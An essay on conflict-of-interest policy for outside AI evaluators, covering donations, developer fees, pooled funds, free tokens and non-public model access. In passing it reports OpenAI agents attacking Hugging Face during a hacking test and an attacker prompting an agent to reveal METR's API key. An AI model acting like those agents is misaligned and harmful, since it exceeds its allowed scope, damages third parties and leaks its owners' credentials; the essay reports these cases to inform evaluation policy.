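# Conflict-of-interest policies for AI evaluators: funding, free model access and disclosure of contract terms

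## Why AI evaluators have conflicts of interest

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models for danger or reviews the company's safety practices. The companies that build the models (developers) test them too, but they also want to sell them, and outsiders can bring specialist knowledge and think of tests that the developers' staff would not. Most conflicts of interest in this field arise because evaluators depend on the company they are judging for the models, records and time they need to do the job well, and in some cases for money.

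### What evaluators do and what access they get

Much of an evaluator's work is testing models before release. Evaluators give a model questions or tasks and analyse its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Some tests measure what the model can do in a field such as hacking or biology, and others check whether it lies or does things nobody assigned. The developer can then fix any problems the testers found or postpone the release.

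Evaluators test models and also review what a developer has written about its own risks. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes both a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

A developer may also ask outsiders to investigate when something goes wrong. In July 2026, during a hacking test, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

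Five bodies come up repeatedly in what follows:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents.
- Apollo Research builds research and tools meant to prevent AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks, and runs evaluations for developers.
- Transluce is an AI research nonprofit whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group.
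- SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body; in November 2024, under its earlier name of AI Safety Institute, it published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its US counterpart, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

METR's history shows how close evaluators and AI developers have been from the start. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, and founded ARC Evals, a project within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The project became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. OpenAI was one of the first companies to work with it.

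Deeper access to a model lets an evaluator test it better, but also gives the evaluator more to lose. With black-box access, an evaluator sends text to a model and reads the output, much as a paying customer would. Non-public access covers what customers cannot buy, such as unreleased models, the raw text in which a model reasons before it answers, models without their safeguards, and internal documents. Most evaluators get only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that they typically get little technical information and little time. Embedded evaluators have the deepest access. They work inside the company with access close to an employee's, an arrangement that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026.

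### What a conflict of interest is

The most useful definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where companies have long paid for research on their own products. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by a US Institute of Medicine committee in 2009, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgment or conduct where a primary interest is at stake.

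A professional's primary interest is what they are there to protect, such as the patient's welfare for a doctor or the integrity of the research for a scientist. For an AI evaluator, it is presumably an accurate and complete account of how dangerous a model is. Secondary interests are other things that might influence the professional's judgment, such as income, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most of these are fine to want, and they become objectionable only when they carry more weight in a professional decision than the primary interest does.

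Conflict-of-interest policies in medicine concentrate on money. The committee did not consider money more corrupting than other interests, but it thought this focus reasonable because money is easier to measure and is the main way companies exert influence, since they cannot award scientific prizes. The second reason applies poorly to AI. A developer can offer an evaluator early access to a model that almost nobody outside the company has seen, which is much like a prize because the evaluator can build a widely read report on it. A policy that covers only payments will miss this benefit.

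Under this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. So a critic who points out that an evaluator depends on OpenAI for access is not accusing anyone of distorting a result. People often hear an accusation anyway, and answer that they would never let the conflict affect them, or that critics should judge the work and ignore the finances. The committee answered the first objection by pointing out that outsiders usually cannot establish a person's motives, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. It answered the second by pointing out that most readers cannot judge the work, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. The second answer is stronger for AI evaluations, because readers cannot rerun a test on a model that the developer has not released.

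Conflicts of interest also differ from bias and error. Bias is a tilt in judgment, and a conflict is a circumstance that makes bias more likely. Bias need not be deliberate. The committee cited social science research suggesting that even small gifts can influence decisions without the recipient noticing. An error is a wrong result, whatever the cause. Removing conflicts does not fix a badly designed test, and an evaluator with no ties to a developer can still miss a dangerous capability because it had four days for a job that needed twenty. An evaluator with many ties can also reach the right result.

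Policy writers should distinguish conflicts of interest from what the committee called conflicts of obligation, in which two duties each have a claim to be primary. For example, an evaluator who finds that a model gives good instructions for making a pathogen has a duty to inform the public and a duty not to spread the instructions. Cutting the instructions from the published report serves safety, but it may look the same to readers as cutting an embarrassing finding to keep a developer friendly, which serves a secondary interest.

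Conflicts also come in degrees. The committee judged their severity by asking how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do:

- Influence becomes more likely as the secondary interest grows in value, as the relationship gets longer and closer, and as the professional has more discretion.
- The harm grows with the importance of the primary interest, with the number of people whom the decision affects, and with the lack of anyone to hold the professional to account.

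AI evaluation does poorly on most of these. The evaluators who spoke to NPR said that no standards govern how they work with developers or what goes into their reports, which leaves much to discretion. Evaluators work with the same few companies year after year. If they wrongly judge a model safe, the mistake could affect far more people than they will ever hear from.

### Five channels of influence

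A developer can influence an evaluator through at least five channels. The examples illustrate these channels, but only the Enron example is evidence that a company used one to change a finding.

- Payment. An evaluator that lives on one developer's contracts cannot easily afford to lose that client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and looked away when signs of fraud appeared. Among AI evaluators, Apollo Research generally asks for a market-rate fee and METR takes none.
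- Free tokens. A token is the unit of text by which developers bill for the use of a model, and a large experiment can consume a great many of them. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation but estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI.
- Non-public access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Each of them can decline to do so next time.
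- Personal ties. METR has disclosed that it works out of a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff. Shares left over from an earlier job at a developer, or hopes of a later one, belong here too.
- Contract control over publication. In the Hugging Face investigation METR was free to describe the broad scope and terms of the engagement. Beyond that, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

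An evaluator that removes one source of conflict usually still has others. METR is the clearest case. It accepts neither fees from AI companies nor donations from employees of the leading ones, but in a disclosure quoted by NPR it acknowledged that free usage and work with non-public models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". The sources of conflict are also linked in practice, because the agreement that gives an evaluator access to an unreleased model generally also sets out what the evaluator may publish about it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much control by the developer over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the independence of the assessment.

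### The developer chooses, and the evaluator waits for the next invitation

Financial auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them, but the law requires listed companies to have an auditor. AI developers in 2026 are under almost no such obligation. Illinois has passed a law that will require yearly outside audits of large developers, but only from 2028, and California's new scheme for designating evaluators does not require any developer to use one (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires outside assessors under specified conditions, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), but developers choose whether to sign the code.

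Evaluations with non-public access generally happen because a developer has invited or bought them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the company then largely decides what the evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results. Evaluators can test models on public sale without an invitation, but they learn nothing about unreleased models that way. Researchers who probe models uninvited also risk losing their access or receiving legal threats, a problem that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) traces through earlier work on audits.

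SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model illustrates the imbalance between evaluators and developers. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, but SecureBio got only four, after it had narrowed the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

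Evaluators probably have some bargaining power with developers. Developers benefit from a credible outsider's report, and six large technology companies promised the White House in September 2026 that they would work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. A well-known one can negotiate better terms, as METR did. Its earlier agreements required it to submit certain reports to companies for approval, but it kept the right to publish the industry-wide *Frontier Risk Report* without their consent. However, METR also let every participant withdraw silently before approving the use of the participant's non-public information, and says that the need for good working relationships shaped that choice.

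Ample funding does little to reduce an evaluator's dependence on developers. METR has secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to Business Standard, which is a lot for an organisation of around 35 people, but it still cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

METR's accounts of its own conduct are the best evidence of how this dependence affects findings, and they suggest a mild but real effect. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR staff knew that their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident, and this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction. METR stands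 by its conclusions in both reports, but outsiders have no good way to check them because most of the relevant material is confidential.

An evaluator's worry about discouraging developers from granting access is partly public-spirited, since everyone is worse off if companies stop letting investigators in. To that extent, it resembles a conflict of obligation. But it also gives the evaluator a reason to go easy on the developer, just as self-interest would. Readers cannot tell which motive is influencing the evaluator, and the evaluator may not know either.

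### Four ways to respond

Once an evaluator has identified a conflict it can do four things about it, alone or in combination.

An evaluation organisation can remove a conflict of interest by refusing a developer's money or having an employee sell shares. It can also keep the relationship but reduce the conflict, for example by capping the income from any one developer or having someone without ties review the judgment calls. A third option is recusal, which keeps the person concerned out of the work affected by the conflict. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) has a recusal rule for anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. Finally, the evaluator can disclose the conflict and leave readers to take it into account.

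The National Academies' *Policies on Conflict of Interest*, written by an Institute of Medicine committee, puts these responses in order. People first report their relationships to their own institution, which decides whether any of them is a conflict. If one is, the institution asks whether the person must give up either the relationship or the work. If neither is necessary, it draws up a plan to manage the conflict and monitors whether the person follows it. The committee observed that institutions tend to reverse this order and remove the conflict only as a last resort. It also called disclosure an essential but insufficient part of any policy, because an institution has to know about a tie to deal with it, but the tie remains after it is disclosed.

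The four responses work better for some channels than for others. An evaluator can refuse money, but refusing non-public access means giving up the tests that need it, so it has to reduce the conflict that access creates and disclose what remains. Recusal works for one employee whose spouse works at a developer, but not when the whole organisation depends on that developer's goodwill, because nobody is left to take over the work.

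Each channel therefore requires a separate policy decision. The rest of the discussion covers these decisions in order: who pays, how to treat free access, which personal ties to allow, what the contract may restrict, what to disclose, and who checks that the evaluator complies.

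## Choosing who pays the evaluator

In September 2026 Anthropic said that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. In the announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it conceded that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Evaluators in 2026 get their money mainly from donations or from fees charged to the developers they assess, with some from governments. Anthropic and several others would like a common fund that developers pay into.

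A good test for any of these arrangements is whether an evaluator will lose its business if it publishes a report that looks bad for a company. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, offered this test in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

### Evidence from other fields

The best evidence that the payer matters comes from outside AI, and the most convincing part of it is a randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there must have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Normally each factory chooses its own auditor and pays the bill. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan took 473 factories and moved a random half of them to a different system for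 two years:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- A separate team went back to some of the factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest auditors.

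The trial simultaneously changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. A policy that copies only the central pool may have a much smaller effect.

Credit rating agencies are a closer match for AI evaluators, because they sell a judgment and depend on their reputation. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares Standard & Poor's ratings with Moody's before and after 1974, when Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had already made issuers pay. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After the switch, its ratings rose and the gap closed. The rise was confined to bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees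 or had weaker credit, where a conflict of interest would have the most effect. Higher ratings are not necessarily wrong, but that pattern is hard to explain without a conflict of interest.

The third body of evidence comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. The data on harms, which are closer to what AI evaluators look for, were too limited to show a difference in either direction. This evidence is also weaker than the Gujarat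 trial because nobody assigned sponsors at random, so the difference may arise because manufacturers fund more promising products.

The same basic incentive exists in AI, because a developer that dislikes one evaluator's reports can hire another. The Cochrane result also suggests that a reader who checks an evaluator's methods may still miss the effect of funding, for instance if the payer influenced the choice of questions. The repeat measurements in Gujarat would be hard to copy, since outsiders cannot rerun tests on an unreleased model.

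But the Gujarat factories also had a stronger motive to find a lenient auditor than AI developers have had so far, because the state could penalise factories for breaking a numerical limit. Few AI evaluations can lead to a legal penalty. As more laws and contracts come to rely on evaluations, developers' motive to find a lenient evaluator will probably grow.

All three studies examine payment by the party being assessed. They give policy writers good reason to be wary of such fees, but they do not show how evaluators behave when their donors have a stake in the result.

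### Donations

METR is the main example of a donor-funded evaluator. It refuses money from AI companies, as well as donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" cover gifts made through an intermediary, such as a fund that legally owns the money but follows the donor's advice. Wealthy people often give this way, and without that wording an employee could use such a fund to get around the ban.

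METR's rule on gifts used to be looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes s quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these gifts below half of its funding. Tightening the rule presumably cost METR some money, since these companies employ many people who are both rich and worried about AI.

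METR has raised a good deal without them. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders based at TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported $71 million in commitments. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to a tax filing cited by CNBC. But donors may pay their commitments over several years, so the $71 million is not a measure of annual income.

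The case for donations is that no developer can punish the evaluator by withholding money, and that the evaluator can do work no developer would commission. METR's *Why donate?* cites a randomised trial in which METR found that experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimate how much AI tools help them. A company that sells coding tools would be very unlikely to pay for such a trial.

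Donations have drawbacks even if every donor is disinterested. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to sustain a large field of assessors. It also leaves charities to cover a cost that some of the world's richest companies create. One large gift can also make an evaluator dependent on a single donor. For example, the Audacious Project's $17 million was more than METR's total contributions for 2024, although METR presumably received it in instalments.

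Donors may also bias findings, but in the opposite direction from a developer's fee. Most people who give to METR do so because they think advanced AI may be dangerous, and they may value an alarming report more than a reassuring one. METR tries to limit donor influence in general by relying on a wide range of independent donors, which works only if those donors would react differently to the same report. Ten foundations that share advisers and a view of AI risk offer less protection than ten with different advisers and views.

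### Donors who own part of a developer

The ban, as worded on METR's donation page, covers employees of AI companies but does not mention people who have invested in them. This gap attracted attention in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators and named METR as a suitable candidate.

The most widely read criticism came from Substack writer Kevin Bass, who claimed that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Bass's post had nearly 5 million views when Protos described it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos did not verify the claim.

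The evidence for each part of Bass's claim differs in strength:

- Moskovitz's stake is well documented. Forbes reported that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and later put the holding at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz himself says that the shares are entirely in his foundation.
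- The route from those shares to METR is less clear. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. METR's public list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though the list ends with "many others" and so is not complete.
- Evidence of influence over METR's findings is missing. Infobae reports criticism of METR's independence by David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, but adds that there is no proof that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions.

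At least two investors besides Moskovitz have a possible connection. Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its $124 million funding round listed Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, as a participant. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder has been Tallinn. The announcement is five years old and does not show what either man owns now, but these cases show that wealthy people who worry about AI sometimes invest in AI companies and also fund those companies' critics.

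Moskovitz responded to the criticism by saying that he gets "no personal benefit" from the shares. This removes his own income as a secondary interest, but his foundation can give away more if Anthropic's value rises. People who run a foundation may care about how much it can give as much as others care about their salaries.

Such an interest seems less likely than a fee to change what an evaluator reports. A donor does not usually commission a particular assessment, and a single METR report may do little to a company's valuation. Someone who wanted only to protect an investment would have little reason to fund an organisation that looks for dangers in it. However, staff who know where the next grant comes from may be a little more careful around that donor's interests without anyone asking them to.

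The bias could also affect how an evaluator treats other companies. Some critics quoted by Infobae accuse METR and Anthropic of seeking regulation that would hurt competitors and open-source projects. If a donor's stake in Anthropic influenced an evaluator, harsh reports on Anthropic's rivals would be as useful to the donor as gentle ones on Anthropic. Someone checking for bias should therefore compare how the evaluator treats different developers, not just look for leniency towards one.

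METR says it is committed to mitigating conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessment reports. Its funding page names donors but doesn't give amounts, so a reader cannot tell whether a donor with shares in Anthropic supplied 1% of METR's income or 40%.

A complete ban on donors who own shares in AI developers would not work, because any foundation with a broad portfolio of American shares owns some of Alphabet and Meta, which both build advanced models. A more practical rule would cover only concentrated holdings. The evaluator could ask every large donor whether it, or the people who control it, owns a stake in a developer above some fixed value or share of their wealth. It could then refuse the gift, cap it, or publish the stake next to the amount given. I expect a cap with publication to be enough in most cases, and refusing the money would exclude many of the people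 most willing to fund this work.

### Fees from the developer

Apollo Research generally asks for "fair market value" because it thinks evaluation should come to resemble larger, well-established industries, in which people are fairly paid for their work. It describes this as the arrangement to use until the field matures and other mechanisms become promising.

Charging developers fees has advantages. The evaluator's income grows with the amount of work, which matters if every important model is to have an outside evaluation, and the developer pays to have its own product checked. An evaluator with paying clients also does not need to persuade a few philanthropists that its work is important.

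Apollo limits the resulting conflict in two main ways. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome, and it accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The second rule stops a developer from rewarding a friendly evaluator with a gift.

Neither rule addresses an evaluator's incentive to please a developer in the hope of another contract. Bond issuers paid Standard & Poor's regardless of the rating it gave, and its ratings still rose. "Fair market value" is also hard to determine when only a few companies buy evaluations of the most advanced models. Apollo's published norms do not limit how much of its income may come from one developer.

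In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, a nonprofit that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit. Apollo considers the change the best way to pursue its mission of reducing extreme risks from AI.

The change makes it easier to raise capital, but shareholders generally want growth, and an evaluator that relies on fees grows by winning more work from developers. Apollo's ban on investments covers the organisations it evaluates but does not mention investment funds that own shares in them, so it has much the same gap as METR's rule on donors. Other evaluators face the same question, including Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries. It announced a $40 million funding round in August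 2026, according to CNBC.

Accenture, which Anthropic pays for evaluation, is a huge company with many other clients. It could comfortably survive losing those fees, which a small evaluator might not. But the two companies have other business together. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a damaging report on Claude could be awkward for its own sales.

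The requirements for evaluators in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) include holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets the requirement for financial independence because of its size. It is less clear whether its heavy use of Claude Code counts as operational dependence, and a policy that uses this term should define it.

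### A fund that developers pay into together

Under a pooled fund, developers would still pay for evaluations, but no developer would pay its own evaluator directly. The most detailed proposal, published by Koivula and Tlaie in Tech Policy Press in July 2025, would have each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated that a company with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute $10 million to $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

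The fund would choose the assessors as well as pay them. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, and would set minimum standards for assessors' track record and security. Assessors would have to rotate away from a company after working with it for a set period. All assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

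Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from German boiler inspection. After a brewery boiler exploded in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. An association that insures a boiler has a financial reason to find faults before it explodes, but an AI assessment fund would not have that reason unless it also paid for the damage.

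A pooled fund removes the threat that one unhappy client will take its fees elsewhere, but the industry still has a shared interest in lenient evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should provide the initial money, which would give developers a strong say when the rules are written. If contributions are voluntary, a company could also stop contributing after a bad report.

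Contributors to the fund would have to agree beforehand to accept whichever assessor it picks, with only narrow grounds for objecting, such as a security problem. In Gujarat the factories had to accept the auditors whom the researchers assigned, but an AI developer can refuse to let an assessor in. Rotation may also be difficult, because few organisations can do this work and a new team has to learn a developer's systems from scratch.

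Anthropic says it would prefer this model or government money in the long term, a position it also took in a June 2026 policy framework, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Meanwhile, under their own arrangement, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. Each company's share is at least four times the largest annual contribution that Koivula and Tlaie had in mind, if their percentage applies to yearly spending. Money on this scale would be enough for a substantial pooled fund, but it also gives Accenture a reason to prefer the present arrangement.

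### Government money

Governments already pay for some evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute is one of METR's donors, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help in assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems.

Public money frees an evaluator from depending on developers or philanthropists. Governments are also the only funders that can make evaluation compulsory, and an evaluator has much less to fear from publishing an unfavorable report if the law requires the developer to grant access.

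But governments have interests of their own. They buy AI systems, want their domestic companies to succeed, and change their priorities after elections. In 2026, for example, CNBC reported that President Trump had praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the companies alone. An evaluator that depended on his administration for funding might hesitate to publish a report calling for intervention.

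Government funding also creates a conflict when the evaluator assesses the government. METR would be badly placed to review the UK AI Security Institute's work, because the institute is both its donor and its partner. A policy should bar evaluators from assessing public bodies that fund them, as it would with any other funder, or at least require prominent disclosure.

Fathom, a policy nonprofit, wants governments to license private evaluators, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, includes the idea. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence does not in itself change who pays the evaluator, but it can still help, because an evaluator worried about losing a client would also have to consider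 losing its licence for careless work.

### How to choose

Each model removes a particular conflict and leaves others in place:

| Who pays | What it removes | What it leaves or creates |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | A developer's power to punish the evaluator by withholding fees | Donors' investments and opinions; dependence on large donors |
| The assessed developer | Dependence on donors' priorities | Fear of losing the client; pressure to sell more work |
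| A pooled industry fund | Dependence on any one developer's fees | The industry's shared interest in lenient assessors; disputes over who runs the fund |
| Government | Financial dependence on developers and donors | Political pressure; the government's own interests in AI |

An evaluator writing its policy in 2026 mostly has to choose between donations and fees, because the kind of pooled fund Koivula and Tlaie propose is not available and government contracts are limited. Donations are the better choice for judgments that public safety may depend on. There is fairly strong evidence against payment by the assessed party, while the worry about donors rests on a plausible incentive, and no case has been demonstrated. An evaluator that cannot raise enough in donations should prefer well-regulated fees to doing no work.

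A donor-funded evaluator should publish the amount of each large gift and any concentrated stake the donor holds in a developer. It should limit the share of its budget that comes from one donor, or from several donors who take the same advice, and it should not show donors draft findings. Unrestricted gifts that run for several years are safer than yearly grants for particular projects, since fewer reports will come out while a renewal is pending. Savings that cover a year's expenses also make it easier to publish findings that a funder may dislike.

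A fee-paid evaluator should fix its price before the work begins and collect it whatever the result. It should sell no other services to the developers it assesses. It should also limit its income from any one developer, which is difficult because there are so few. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when one listed audit client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row. An evaluator would need at least seven clients of similar size to stay under 15% with each, and there are hardly that many companies building the most advanced models. It would have to find other income, perhaps from governments or donors, or accept a higher limit and explain why.

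Who selects the evaluator may matter as much as who pays. METR and Accenture both now work inside Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture and not METR, but it chose both. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts have raised concerns about both Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own evaluators. An evaluator cannot fix this through its own funding policy, but it can publish who approached whom and whether the developer considered other candidates. A developer can go further by letting an outside body choose the evaluator, even if the developer still pays.

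## Free model access and what it is worth

METR refuses money from AI companies, but it says it uses "significant free tokens" for its evaluations, research and engineering, in addition to the non-public access that several developers give it. An evaluator that refuses fees usually has to accept some help of this kind, because it cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

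Free model access is partly a gift and partly a requirement for evaluation. A policy has to separate the two, because evaluators can reasonably refuse gifts but can't test a model without access to it.

### Which tokens are a gift

A good way to tell whether free model access is a gift is to ask whether the evaluator could have used another company's model for the job. An evaluator testing the donor's own model could not, so the free tokens are mainly a working condition, like a safety inspector's access to a factory. If the evaluator paid for these tokens, the developer would earn money from its own assessment.

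Free tokens are a gift when an evaluator uses them for work other than evaluation. If its engineers write software with a free model, the evaluator saves money it would otherwise have spent on that model or a competing one. This is much like a cash donation that it can spend only on the donor's products. METR's statement covers both evaluation and other work but does not give the share of tokens used for each.

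Some uses of free tokens are harder to classify. An evaluator might use one developer's free tokens to score thousands of transcripts from a rival's model. This is safety testing, but a different model could have done the scoring, so the tokens are a gift. They also tie the evaluator to one company while it judges a competitor. Research on new testing methods needs strong models, but rarely those of one particular company. A cautious policy would also count free tokens for this research as a gift, unless the research is about the donor's model.

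### The stolen METR key

A theft in March 2026 showed how much free model access can be worth and how loosely an evaluator may track it. METR (2026) disclosed in August that one of its researchers had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server held an API key, a code that lets software use a developer's models and charges the usage to an account. The researcher had put the server behind a Google login, but a flaw in the app, which was "vibe-coded" (built largely by prompting an AI), silently disabled the login and left the server open to the internet for several days.

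An attacker found the server, prompted an agent on it to reveal METR's API key, and used the key for three weeks to run publicly available models. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which a developer that METR did not name had granted to it for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that this sum is the credits' commercial value, not a direct financial loss.

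METR gave three reasons why it failed to notice:

- Its staff were used to running experiments that consume huge numbers of tokens, and to seeing error messages that often meant nothing.
- Its internal dashboard did not show all users the data on requests that the developer had turned away for exceeding usage limits.
- METR was not paying for the tokens, so its spending had no natural ceiling, and at the time there was no way to set a limit on this kind of key.

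A paying customer finds out about a misused API key sooner than an evaluator with free access, if only from the bill. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a team of three developers in Mexico who faced about $82,000 in charges after someone allegedly misused their key for two days.

A thief ran up the $600,000 total, so it does not measure METR's own use of free tokens. It does show that the account allowed an average of about $200,000 of usage a week on top of METR's own. The Hugging Face investigation is a better guide to METR's use. That single project used roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI, equal to about 3% of all the contributions METR received in 2024.

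The theft also matters for disclosure, because an evaluator that cannot see $600,000 leaving an account probably cannot report reliably how much it has received from each developer. METR has since added spending alerts to keys where possible and now monitors them for unusual use. It did this for security, but an evaluator needs the same records to report its free tokens accurately. If the developer sets no limit, the size of the gift depends on how much the evaluator uses.

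### Three ways to value the same access

An evaluator can value free access by its list price, by what it costs the developer, or by what the evaluator would spend to replace it. These methods can produce very different figures.

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator 60 billion tokens over a year. The evaluator spends 20 billion of them on testing the developer's public models and 40 billion on other work, such as writing software. The developer also gives it two weeks to test an unreleased model, which uses another 2 billion tokens, and spends $48,000 of staff time supporting that testing. The list price for the public models is $5 per million tokens, and a million tokens of any model cost the developer $1 to supply. For its other work, the evaluator could switch to a cheaper model at $0.50 per million tokens, but switching would take $30,000 of staff time.

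| Method (all figures invented) | Testing the developer's public models | Other work | Two weeks with an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $100,000 | $200,000 | No list price |
| Developer's cost | $20,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Evaluator's cost of replacement | $100,000 | $50,000 | No substitute at any price |

Leaving out the unreleased model, the tokens are worth $300,000 at list price and $150,000 at replacement cost, but cost the developer only $60,000.

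List price is the best figure to publish because outsiders can check it. It probably overstates the benefit, since large customers often negotiate discounts and people use more when access is free. The developer's cost shows how little a company can spend to buy goodwill, but an evaluator will rarely know that figure. Replacement cost is the best guide to the strength of the conflict because it measures what the evaluator would lose if the developer withdrew its help.

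### Why non-public access gives a developer more influence

In the example, the two weeks with the unreleased model cost the developer less than the public tokens did, but they are the only part the evaluator cannot replace. Non-public access has no market price because developers do not sell it, but outsiders clearly value it. METR said that hackers who probed its systems in May 2026 may have been trying to get access to the most advanced models.

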